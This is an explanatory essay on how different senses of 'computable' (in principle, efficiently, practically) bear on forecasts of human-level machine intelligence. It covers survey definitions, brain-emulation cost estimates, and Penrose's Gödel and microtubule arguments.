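# Whether a brain too costly to simulate counts as computable in AI forecasts

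## What it means to call a brain computable

In artificial intelligence (AI) and the philosophy of mind, a brain counts as computable if some computer program could reproduce its behaviour. This idea underlies many forecasts of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly, machines that can do the intellectual work humans do. The usual reasoning is that brains are physical and computers can simulate physical things, so a machine as capable as a person must be possible and only its date is uncertain. A forecaster can accept these premises and still doubt that anyone will ever build the machine. The program might exist mathematically but need more computing power than anyone will ever have, or be too hard for anyone to write. Whether a brain is computable in that case depends on what "computable" means, and the word's oldest meaning comes from mathematical logic.

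### Turing machines and their limits

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised machine modelled on a person calculating by rule with pencil and paper. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) describes a simple version with a paper tape, as long as the job requires, divided into squares that each hold a 0 or a 1. A device on the tape reads one square at a time and, following a fixed, finite program, prints or erases a symbol or moves one square left or right. A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any input to that function, stops after finitely many steps with the right output. The definition sets no limit on time, memory or money. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can read any other machine's program from its tape and carry it out, which is in essence what a laptop does.

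Some functions cannot be computed by any Turing machine. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs for ever. Running the program and waiting does not settle the question, because a program that has not stopped yet may still stop later. The proof that no program can solve the problem is by contradiction. If a program H gave the right answer in every case, a programmer could use it to build a program D. D would take the text of any program, use H to determine whether that program stops when its input is its own text, and do the opposite, running for ever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if H's answer is "runs for ever". Given its own text, D would therefore run for ever if it stops, and stop if it runs for ever, so H cannot exist. The result rules out a single method that works for all programs,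 but as Rapaport points out, a check that works for some particular program may well exist.

Other problems are computable but impossible to solve in practice. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson 2011) takes an example from a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. The problem is to decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a fixed formal system of mathematics. A computer can always do this by checking all 2^n strings of n bits for one that encodes a valid proof. For n = 1000, there are about 10^301 strings. A machine that checked 10^18 of them every second would need about 10^283 seconds, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before then. Gödel wanted to know whether a much faster method might exist, since it would let machines take over the mathematician's work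 on yes-or-no questions. This is now the P versus NP problem, and nearly all specialists assume that no such method exists.

### Computable physical objects

Computability is defined for functions on whole numbers, so the definition has to be extended to cover a brain. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, does this by treating the ways of preparing a physical system as its inputs, and the measurements one could then make on it, with their results, as its outputs. A computer perfectly simulates the system if some program makes the two indistinguishable from outside. Where chance plays a part, only the probabilities have to match. For a brain, the inputs would be signals arriving along the sensory nerves and the outputs would be signals leaving for the muscles. The program would have to produce remarks with the same probabilities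 as a particular person would, but it would not have to predict which remarks that person will actually make.

A physical object is usually called computable if some program can reproduce its behaviour to a stated precision. The definition doesn't require an exact match because quantities in classical physics vary continuously, while a Turing machine works with separate symbols. Deutsch notes that a Turing machine can therefore only approximate a classical system in discrete steps.

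The definition concerns behaviour only. As Rapaport remarks, AI research has to show only that what the brain does is computable, not that the brain is a computer. In an extreme example from Aaronson, two people never exchange more than 10^20 bits before one of them is satisfied that the other has a mind. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, with the other person's next reply beside each. The table would be far too large for the observable universe, but it is finite, and a Turing machine could look up the replies. Any bounded stretch of human conversation is therefore computable, whatever goes on inside the head. This poses a difficulty for the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no machine can match human mathematicians. It also gives a forecaster little help, because nobody will ever build the table. A simulation, which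 calculates the states of a physical system from a model of it, might produce the same replies in vastly less space.

### The Church-Turing thesis and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

The Church-Turing thesis does not establish that the brain is computable, though people who believe this sometimes cite it. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that "effective" is a technical term for procedures that consist, among other things, of a finite number of exact instructions. A person could follow these procedures with pencil and paper. The dispute is over whether neurons follow such procedures. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls this misuse of the thesis the Church-Turing fallacy. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church-Turing Thesis, and the Church-Turing Fallacy*,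 describes it as supposing that, if the mind is a mechanism, the thesis guarantees that Turing machines can simulate mental capacities. He finds what may be its earliest instance in von Neumann.

Concluding that a brain is computable requires a premise about physics, and Deutsch proposed one. His principle, now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is that a universal computing machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. "Finite means" requires, roughly, that only a finite part of the machine changes at each step, under a rule that one can write down in full. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, but a quantum computer cannot compute any function on whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot. According to Nielsen (2015), in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, its advantage is speed in simulating quantum processes,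 which ordinary computers often simulate so slowly that the task is effectively impossible.

The principle is a conjecture, which Deutsch presented as an empirical claim with the same standing as the conservation of energy. A physical device that solves the halting problem is logically possible, and if a theory that predicted one survived its tests, physicists would have to reject the principle. Nielsen considered a weaker form, which allows approximation and quantum computers but requires the simulation to be efficient. He reported in 2015 that nobody had derived even this form from the laws of physics. Physicists had no settled theory of quantum gravity to derive it from. John Preskill and his collaborators had shown how to simulate several simple quantum field theories efficiently, but not the full Standard Model of particle physics, and Nielsen knew of no systematic analysis for general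 relativity.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who hold that human-level AI is impossible, also argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the principle is widely accepted but unproven. They are right, but it is less clear that this helps their case about brains. The gaps Nielsen describes concern evaporating black holes, singularities in space-time and the finer details of particle physics. Anyone who wants to exempt the brain from the principle because of these gaps has to explain why thinking would depend on them.

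### Three senses of "computable"

Three senses of the word matter for forecasts:

- Computable in principle: some Turing machine produces the required output in finitely many steps, with no limit on time, memory or cost.
- Efficiently computable: a machine can do so with resources that grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
- Practically simulable: people can run the simulation with the hardware, data, models and money that they will have by a stated date.

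A polynomial in n, the size of the problem, is built from fixed powers of n, such as n^2 or n^3. An exponential such as 2^n has n in the exponent, and for large enough n it exceeds any polynomial. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n^2 steps, which counts as efficient. The fastest method Aaronson cites for the reverse task, splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors on an ordinary computer, takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, which counts as inefficient.

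The list runs from the loosest sense to the strictest. Brute-force proof search is computable in principle but not efficient. An efficient program may still not be practically simulable, because it needs a computer that nobody can pay for, or measurements of a living brain that no instrument can make. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the idea that an efficient program might exist that passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a machine and tries to tell which it is, but that finding the program would take exponential resources. A computer could then simulate the brain efficiently, but perhaps only with a program that no human could ever write. Of the three senses, only practical simulability depends on the date. A brain that can't be simulated in practice in 2030 may be simulable in 2080, while its computability in principle never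 changes.

### Why growth rates are only a rough guide

The ordering can fail, because an inefficient method may be usable on a small enough problem. This matters for the brain because complexity theory studies how the resources a computation needs grow with the size of the problem, while a forecaster wants to know the resources needed at one fixed size, about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses (Aaronson's round figures). Aaronson lists this among the common criticisms of his field, since a statement about growth towards infinity need not logically imply anything about a particular finite n. He contrasts an exponential algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps with a polynomial one that takes n^10000. At n = 1000, the exponential formula gives barely more than 1 and the polynomial gives 10^30000. Such algorithms are rare, and in practice "polynomial" has matched "usable" often enough for computer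 scientists to treat the two as the same. Aaronson thinks the reason for this match still needs to be explained.

Two programs that simulate a brain can differ enormously in running time even if both run in polynomial time and so count as efficient by definition. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advancing a simulation by one moment took n^2 operations, where n is the number of neurons, about 10^11. That would be 10^22 operations, or a little under three hours on a machine that performs 10^18 a second. If it took n^3 operations, the same machine would need about 30 million years, too long for the program to be worth funding.

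Growth rates are useful to a forecaster when the quantity in question really varies, as the length of a conversation does. Aaronson formulates a speculation that would suit a sceptic, which is that any program that passes the Turing test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test, so that the giant table of replies is essentially the best anyone can do. If that were true, no computer in the observable universe could simulate a human brain. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for it, and sees little hope of a proof while mathematicians cannot settle even P versus NP. One reason to doubt it is that a program that advances a model of the brain moment by moment does roughly twice the work for a conversation twice as long. If such a model exists, the computation needed grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, and the argument has to be about how much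 computation each moment takes.

### The existence proof

Forecasters often reason from the fact that brains exist to the conclusion that equally intelligent machines can exist. This argument goes by the name of the existence proof. Landgrebe and Smith set out its physical core in order to attack it, and with the steps about intelligence and engineering added it runs as follows:

1. Human brains have human-level intelligence.
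2. A human brain is a finite physical system, and physical laws govern how it changes.
3. So human-level intelligence is possible for a physical system.
4. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system to any stated precision (the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, in its approximate form).
5. So a computer program with human-level intelligence is possible.
6. So human-level machine intelligence is possible, and people will build it sooner or later.

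The word "possible" may change its meaning between steps 5 and 6. In step 3 it has a very strong sense, since brains already exist and each fits inside a skull. Step 4 carries the brain's behaviour over to a computer, but not its compactness or low running costs. Step 5 therefore gives us only a program that is possible in principle, and the giant table of replies would qualify. Step 6 needs something people can afford and know how to make. Using Nielsen's efficient version of the principle in step 4 would strengthen step 5, but for a system of one fixed size, "efficient" doesn't specify how much the simulation would cost. The gap between possible in principle and possible in practice closes only if a brain can practically be simulated, or if engineers can reach the same intelligence without simulating a brain.

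Careful writers on both sides distinguish what is computable in principle from what can be done in practice. Rapaport, who defends AI's prospects, claims only that no known logical or mathematical reason rules it out, and he grants that limits of ingenuity, time and funding may leave some problems permanently unsolved. He quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who sees no obstacle in principle to human-level AI and treats its likelihood in practice as a separate matter. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can obtain the model of the brain's dynamics and the starting conditions, which is mainly an objection to step 6. They do not claim that the dynamics would be uncomputable once known.

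A forecaster can therefore assign, without contradiction, a 99% probability to step 5 and a 5% probability that anyone will simulate a brain by 2100. Saying "the brain is computable" fits the first estimate but can easily mislead a reader about the second.

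## Settle what the forecast asks

Which sense of "computable" matters depends on the wording of the forecast. Some questionnaires are about whether a human-level machine could exist at all. Others are about when people will have one, or when one will work for less than a human wage. A brain that only a government could afford to simulate would count as computable in a forecast about whether such a machine could exist, but not in one about wages.

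### A questionnaire that separated possibility from dates

*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a web application for working out when human-level AI might arrive. Users gave a probability distribution for each of several quantities, such as how much computation a model of the brain takes and how long the number of transistors that fit cheaply on a chip would keep doubling about every two years (Moore's law). The program then calculated which dates followed from these answers. One purpose was to let two people who disagree about AI find the belief that divides them.

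*Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, the introduction to the website The Uncertain Future, divides the problem into four parts. The user first judges whether human-level AI is possible in principle, then estimates how long it would take if research went on undisturbed. The other two parts adjust this estimate for catastrophes that could interrupt research and for ways of enhancing human brains that could speed it up.

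The opening question was how likely it is that any type of non-biological human-level AI, including a simulation of the human brain, is possible in principle. Users were instructed to ignore whether anyone would create it in practice. The question therefore concerns computability in principle, so the answer should not be lower because a simulation would be too expensive to run. The answer could also be above zero even if the brain is uncomputable, because the question covers any type of AI and a design unlike the brain might still work.

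Users could click a button to load a preset answer. The buttons gave 5% for the philosopher John Searle, 1% for Penrose and 90% for the physicist Stephen Hawking. A fourth gave 1% for Michael Denton, William Dembski and other contributors to the book *Are We Spiritual Machines?* The makers based these numbers on their interpretations of short passages or summaries, and said so in the button captions.

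Some of the interpretations fit the question better than others. Hawking gives a version of the existence proof when he argues that if complicated molecules can make humans intelligent, equally complicated circuits can do the same for computers. The makers summarised Denton and Dembski's position as the view that human-level AI is implausible "even given arbitrary computing power", which suits a question about possibility in principle. But the reason they gave, that the brain is not a computer, does not make its behaviour uncomputable.

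The 5% for Searle is harder to defend. In the passage beside his button, he argues that no program alone is sufficient for thinking. But The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* define human-level AI by its competence at solving problems, taking initiative and achieving goals in the real world, and add that it need not be conscious. Someone could therefore accept Searle's whole argument and still enter 90%. The 1% for Penrose rests on a summary that attributes consciousness and creativity to quantum effects unique to human neurology. Since the makers counted quantum computers as non-biological hardware, quantum effects alone would not justify the 1%. It also requires the premise that no machine could reproduce what those effects do.

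### Where doubts about cost belonged

A later question was how much computing power a simulation of the human brain would require. Users were supposed to assume that human-level AI based on a brain simulation was definitely possible, because the program had already accounted for their opening answer. Any doubts about how much computing power was needed therefore belonged in this later answer. For one high estimate (about 10^19 operations a second), the makers noted that fast enough computers might arrive around 2035, or much later and "possibly never" if hardware stopped improving.

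The Uncertain Future left the brain simulation's level of detail to the user. It said a simulation might run on the hardware of the time, or might need a computer a billion times faster than the best supercomputer then available. It called such a simulation "neuromorphic AI", meaning a software model of the brain detailed enough to duplicate general intelligence without its programmers understanding how it all works.

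Users also had to estimate when people would understand the brain well enough to write the software. One preset for this question came from an article by the journalist John Horgan, who reported the neurobiologist Steven Rose's doubts that a computer could encode the brain's software. The makers took this to imply that nobody will ever get the software right, but the form could not record "never". It stored dates as log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the number of years after 1950 follows a bell curve. The setting for Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain simulation project, was 1.832, which gives 2018 (10^1.832 is about 68). Horgan's was 2.5, which gives 2266 (10^2.5 is about 316). His distribution was narrow, with about two-thirds of the probability between 2213 and 2330.

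For a forecast covering sixty years, the difference between 2266 and never hardly matters. But a user who wanted to say "never" might have gone back to the opening question and entered a low number, which would have been a serious mistake. A 5% answer to that question caps the probability of every kind of non-biological AI at 5%, including designs not based on the brain. A user who thought only that brains take too much computing power to simulate should have entered a high number for possibility and a very large one for computing power.

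Separating the questions also had a drawback, which the makers acknowledged. The program treated uncertainty about hardware as independent of uncertainty about brain science and scanning. If a simulation had to copy individual neurons, both requirements would rise, and if a coarse model were enough, both would fall. A brain that takes a great deal of computing power to simulate is therefore also likely to be hard to measure and model, so the two probabilities shouldn't be multiplied as if they were unrelated.

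### Surveys in which price is part of the definition

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask when an event will happen, so the answers depend on how the survey defines the event. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first in a series of surveys associated with AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines. Its 352 respondents had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Its designers chose this definition because they expected profound social consequences if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively than people.

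A working simulation of a brain would not meet this definition if it cost more than the person it replaced. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), kept the wording and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents should therefore ignore delays caused by employers being slow to buy machines or customers preferring people, but the price condition still applies. A machine that could do any job for $5,000 an hour might be feasible, but it would not count as HLMI in this survey.

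The combined forecast from 1,714 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming no major disruption to science. A year earlier the 50% date had been 2060. In the same survey, the 50% date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. Yet machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, and the 2017 version of the occupation question had the same price condition. The 69-year gap is therefore probably an effect of phrasing. If respondents react that strongly to the difference between "tasks" and "occupations", we can't tell from their dates how much weight they gave to the words "more cheaply". That is a reason not to treat 2047 as the date for a cheap machine and infer that researchers expect an expensive one somewhat sooner.

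Other questionnaires define HLMI without a price condition. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent out one that was reprinted more than a decade later in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). It defines HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A set of brain simulations could meet this definition at any price, provided someone could run them. Even the meaning of the H varies. It stood for "high-level" in the 2016 survey and "human-level" in a 2019 follow-up, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Anyone comparing medians from different years therefore has to check the full definitions first.

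The Forecasting Research Institute uses a stricter test of skill. Its monthly panel, LEAP, consists of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and "superforecasters", who have strong forecasting records. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026. In that survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A machine could pass this test however expensive it was to run. But a simulation of one brain almost certainly could not, because no single person is that good at law, accountancy, programming and every other such occupation. Passing would take a collection of simulated experts, and the forecaster would have to decide whether a collection counts.

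The experts' median probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists was 80%. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. These dates are not directly comparable with the 2047 of the AI Impacts survey, because they exclude cases in which AGI arrives after 2100 or never. An expert who held both median views would give AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). Someone who thinks human-level machines are possible in principle but will always be unaffordable should lower the 80%, not change the 2050.

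### The price of an emulated hour

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus can forecast the price directly. The question *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* concerns the cost of one hour of subjective run time, or an hour as the emulated person would experience it. Pricing subjective hours makes sense because an emulation might run faster or slower than a living brain. In June 2026 the median forecast was $5,306, and the middle half of the distribution ran from about $90 to $236,000. Only 41 people had made forecasts, so the median is weak evidence and the range may be more informative. A year earlier the median was $7,223, with an 8.8% probability that an hour would cost more than $1 billion.

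Anyone who forecasts this price assumes that somebody has already emulated a brain. The forecast price then helps show whether the emulation would meet the AI Impacts definition. The June forecast implies about a 25% chance that the first emulation would cost less than a professional paid $90 an hour. The chance of meeting the definition immediately must be lower, because "every task" includes work that people do for much less than $90 an hour.

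The price could fall later, and the definition would then affect the date. In October 2025, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. Suppose the first emulation costs $5,306 an hour and has to compete with workers who earn $20. Its price would have to fall by a factor of 265, or about eight halvings, which would take 16 years if we assume, for illustration, that it halves every two years. The emulation would exist in 2073 but would not undercut those workers until about 2090. Another kind of AI might well undercut them first, and Metaculus forecasters gave only a 1% chance that brain emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence.

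*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour while running at up to about five times the speed of a living brain. At full speed that is $4,000 to $16,000 per subjective hour, a range that includes the Metaculus median. The essay concludes that emulations would cost tens to hundreds of times more than people for the same amount of thinking. Such a brain is practically simulable, but it is too expensive to count as HLMI under the AI Impacts definition.

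### Computability in the MTAIR model

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a software model of the main disagreements about catastrophic risks from AI, which can take users' probability estimates as inputs. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can, individually or collectively, perform almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or can learn them quickly by human standards. The MTAIR team chose "high-level" over the more familiar "human-level" because they thought the latter carried assumptions about intelligence that not everyone shares. Their definition sets no limit on price, and it includes machines that perform the tasks collectively, so a collection of simulated experts can count as HLMI.

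MTAIR includes several routes to HLMI. Each succeeds when its hardware and software are both ready, and the earliest success sets the date. Price affects whether the hardware is ready, which the model determines by dividing the budget of a possible HLMI project by the price of computing. The budget starts at that of the most expensive AI project as of 2021. It can rise to about 1% of the richest country's GDP if a government launches an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. For the United States, that is now around $300 billion a year, hundreds of times the $175 million to $700 million it would cost to run the LessWrong essay's emulation continuously for a year. On price, MTAIR requires that one project can afford the machine, whereas the AI Impacts survey requires the machine to be cheaper than the people it replaces.

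Some brains would be too expensive for even a government to simulate. The MTAIR team expected computing power per dollar to level off eventually, because of physical limits or the rising cost of research and factories. If a brain simulation needed more computation than the largest budget could buy after that point, it would never be achieved in the model, however long the forecast ran.

The emulation route also requires researchers to be able to scan a brain, know enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, simulate a body for it, and overcome legal and social resistance. None of these conditions is about whether a brain is computable in principle. A user who agrees with Penrose would have to represent that view as a hardware or neuroscience requirement that nobody ever meets. The Uncertain Future's opening question handled this better because it separated "no program could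 do it" from "nobody will manage it".

MTAIR uses "emulation" loosely. The simulated brain has to behave in a humanlike way and meet the definition of HLMI, but it doesn't have to predict what the original person would do. The team compared this to producing realistic weather, which is much easier than forecasting the actual weather. Showing that nobody could predict a particular brain's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out the emulation route.

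Rejecting brain emulation entirely would change only part of an MTAIR forecast, because machine learning and other routes to HLMI would remain possible. The model also estimates dates by comparing HLMI with earlier technological projects and by extrapolating trends in automation, neither of which requires simulating a brain.

### The same brain under each question

The table uses the emulation from the LessWrong essay as its test case. That emulation works, and a government or a large company could run it, but no employer would choose it over a person. A brain too expensive for anyone to simulate would pass only the test in the first row.

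| Question asked | Sense of "computable" it needs | Does a brain that can be simulated only at ruinous cost pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The Uncertain Future, opening question: is non-biological human-level AI possible in principle? | Computable in principle | Yes. Cost is irrelevant. |
| The Uncertain Future, later questions: how much computing power does a simulation need, and when will people understand the brain well enough? | Practically simulable, assuming possibility in principle | Yes, but only once the hardware and the brain science are available. Cost delays the date. |
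| *Future progress in artificial intelligence*: when can a machine do most professions as well as a typical human? | Practically simulable at any price | Yes, if simulations cover most professions. |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*: when can machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers? | Practically simulable for less than a worker's pay | No, until the price falls below human wages. |
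| LEAP: when will AI outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation? | Practically simulable, with very high skill | Not on its own. A collection of simulated experts might pass on skill. |
| MTAIR: when can machines, individually or collectively, do almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks? | Practically simulable within one project's budget | Yes, if simulations together cover the tasks and the project can pay for them. |
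| Metaculus: when will someone first emulate a whole human brain? | Practically simulable at any price | Yes. |
| Metaculus: what will an hour of emulated brain time cost? | Practically simulable, by assumption | Yes. The cost is the quantity to forecast. |

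## Test claims that no computer could match a brain

A forecaster who thinks human-level AI is impossible in principle needs an argument that no program, however large or slow, could do what a brain does. The philosopher John Lucas made the best-known argument of this kind, and Penrose developed it at book length. It starts from a theorem of Gödel's about the limits of formal proof.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

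A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which a machine can derive theorems. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In Aaronson's summary, Lucas and Penrose argue that human mathematicians can see that such a system is consistent, through a kind of direct perception of mathematical truth. They conclude that no computer can simulate a mathematician, because a computer working by fixed rules could not see that its own rules are consistent.

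Penrose's 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind* contains a version about programs that is easier to check. The physicist Stapp, in *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*, reconstructs it line by line. It concerns programs that never stop, some of which are easy to recognise. A program that searches for a whole number that is not the sum of four squares will run for ever, because Lagrange proved that there is no such number. The argument assumes that mathematicians recognise these programs by computation, and derives a contradiction:

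1. List all the programs that take one whole number as input, and write C_q(n) for program number q running on input n.
2. Suppose that mathematicians recognise endless programs by computation. Then some program A captures everything they can find out: A(q, n) stops if they can know that C_q(n) never stops, and otherwise runs for ever.
3. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) depends on only one number, so it must be somewhere on the list, say at number k. A(n, n) is then the same computation as C_k(n).
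4. Let n be k. Now A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation.
5. If this computation stopped, mathematicians could know that it never stops, and what they know is true. So it never stops.
6. Anyone who has followed the argument now knows that C_k(k) never stops. But A(k, k) never stops either, so A has missed something that mathematicians can know, which contradicts step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 use the same device as the halting problem proof, giving a program its own text as input. If the argument works, no program captures human mathematical insight, and if that insight is a physical process, some physical process in the brain must be uncomputable.

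### Human error and the missing number k

Step 5 assumes that mathematicians are sound, meaning that whatever they claim to know is true. Real mathematicians make mistakes, and Aaronson gives the example of Gottlob Frege, who was wrong about the consistency of a formal system. If A simulates a real mathematician, mistakes included, then A(k, k) might stop after wrongly concluding that it never stops. That would be an error but not a contradiction, so the theorem does not apply to a computer that may make occasional mistakes, as people do.

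A defender could say the argument is about an ideal mathematician who never errs. This rescues step 5, but a forecast is about whether machines can match real mathematicians. Savelyev (2018), in *Non-computability of human intelligence*, claims to reach Penrose's conclusion using Turing machines without Gödel's theorem. According to the abstract, he still assumes "a certain weak soundness hypothesis", so anyone who rejects soundness has no reason to accept his version either.

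Stapp objects to step 2 because mathematicians may recognise different endless programs by quite different methods, and he sees no reason to expect one finite rule that leads from every problem to its proof. This objection seems too quick, because a simulation of the mathematician's brain, given the problem and run until it reaches a verdict, would itself be such a rule. Stapp's objection to step 6 is better. To know that C_k(k) never stops, the mathematician has to know k, which encodes the complete rules by which his own brain works, down to the atoms. A superhuman mind that knew those rules could draw the conclusion, but a human reader of the proof learns only that some such k exists. Penrose does not show that a computable brain could not work that out.

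Even if all these objections failed, the argument would show only that the machine can't recognise a truth about a program built from its own code, a task no employer needs done. Penrose believes that human understanding in general has a non-computable element, but the six steps don't establish this for law or accountancy.

### Penrose's appeal to unknown physics

The brain can do something uncomputable only if the laws of physics allow it. Penrose looks for an uncomputable process in quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states. He proposes that a superposition collapses into a single state by itself when its gravitational effects become large enough. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff developed this into a theory of the brain called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. In this theory, the superpositions occur in microtubules,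 hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that help cells keep their shape.

*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the time before collapse as t = ħ/E, where ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics and E is the gravitational energy needed to separate the superposed masses. Collapse happens sooner when more matter takes part. Penrose and Hameroff originally chose 25 milliseconds for t, to match a 40 Hz rhythm in the brain's electrical activity. Collapse in that time requires about 2 × 10^10 tubulins to share a quantum state, out of roughly 10^19 in the brain.

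The superposition also has to last that long, and decoherence is an obstacle. When a molecule bounces off an ion, its path afterwards depends on where the ion was. If the ion was in a superposition of two places, the collision in effect records which one, and the superposition becomes unobservable. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how fast this happens in the brain. About a million sodium ions cross a neuron's membrane when it fires, so a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting has a million ions on both sides at once, and a single collision is enough to make the superposition unobservable. Tegmark found that such states last between 10^-20 and 10^-19 seconds, and that a superposition of an electrical disturbance travelling along a microtubule lasts about 10^-13 seconds, while the relevant events in the brain take 10^-3 to 10^-1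 seconds. He concluded that the brain is a classical system as far as thinking is concerned, and that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with simulating it as one.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* They agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, but said that Orch OR doesn't need this. They argued that Tegmark had analysed the wrong microtubule model. He assumed that the superposed states were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. In Orch OR the separation is about the width of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times smaller. The estimated lifetime of the superposition is inversely proportional to this distance, so using the smaller distance makes it about ten million times longer. After also correcting for the electrical properties of tubulin and its surroundings, Hagan and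 colleagues estimated a lifetime of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds.

| Quantum state | Estimated lifetime in seconds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron both firing and resting | 10^-20 to 10^-19 | Tegmark |
| Disturbance at two places on a microtubule | 10^-13 | Tegmark |
| Tubulin with nucleus-sized separation | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | Hagan and colleagues |
| The same, with microtubules shielded by gel and ordered water | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | Hagan and colleagues |

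Only the last row reaches the 25 milliseconds of the original theory, and it depends on the shielding. Hagan and colleagues assume that a gel of the protein actin surrounds bundles of microtubules and keeps disturbances hundreds of nanometres away. They also object that Tegmark's formula makes quantum states decay faster as the temperature falls, the opposite of what physicists observe. According to *Quantum Models of Mind*, this objection is based on a mistake about the temperature range.

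### Recent claims about microtubules

Supporters of Orch OR now have experiments to cite as well as calculations. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) points to superradiance, in which many molecules emit light collectively. Experimenters have observed it in microtubules at room temperature. Other experiments suggest that energy travels about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule, further than classical models predict. The mechanism is unknown, according to *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025).

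*Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. The experiment came from Wiest's own laboratory, and he describes the effect as large. The result suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but not that the mechanism is quantum. Microtubules also carry proteins and transmitters to the synapses, so a drug that acts on them might affect anaesthesia through ordinary chemistry. Wiest considers this explanation and thinks that current evidence doesn't support it.

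Most of the quantum evidence comes from microtubules outside the living brain, and Ma and Wang consider its relevance to an intact brain uncertain. The quantum state they cite from one experiment lasted about 10^-8 seconds, about two million times too short for a collapse every 25 milliseconds. Later versions of Orch OR need only 10^-7 seconds, but they require about 10^15 tubulins to share the state. The review *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* reports that nobody has demonstrated quantum processing by microtubules in a living organism. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* argues for making the decisive measurement, so supporters seem to accept that it has not been made yet.

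Much of this research is about consciousness, which forecasts of HLMI usually don't address. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) treats consciousness and intelligence as separate in principle, even if they turn out to occur together. If microtubules produced experience without affecting what people can do, a simulation that left them out would still be able to do the same things.

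### Quantum effects would raise the cost

Even if microtubules do hold long-lived quantum states, as supporters claim, the brain would still be computable in principle, because Turing machines can compute anything quantum computers can. A Turing machine could take longer, but according to Aaronson, by an exponential factor at most.

The exponential factor could still make simulation infeasible. A direct simulation of n quantum objects with two states each must track 2^n numbers. For 50 objects that is about 10^15 numbers, which requires a lot of memory but not an unrealistic amount. For 300 it is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If 2 × 10^10 tubulins shared one quantum state, no ordinary computer could simulate that state directly. A large enough quantum computer might, so even then the obstacles would be resources and engineering.

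Smaller-scale quantum effects need not add much computation to a brain simulation. Ordinary chemistry is also quantum mechanical, but a neuron model can use measured reaction rates instead of simulating the underlying quantum mechanics. A model could probably treat the movement of energy over a few nanometres of a microtubule in the same way.

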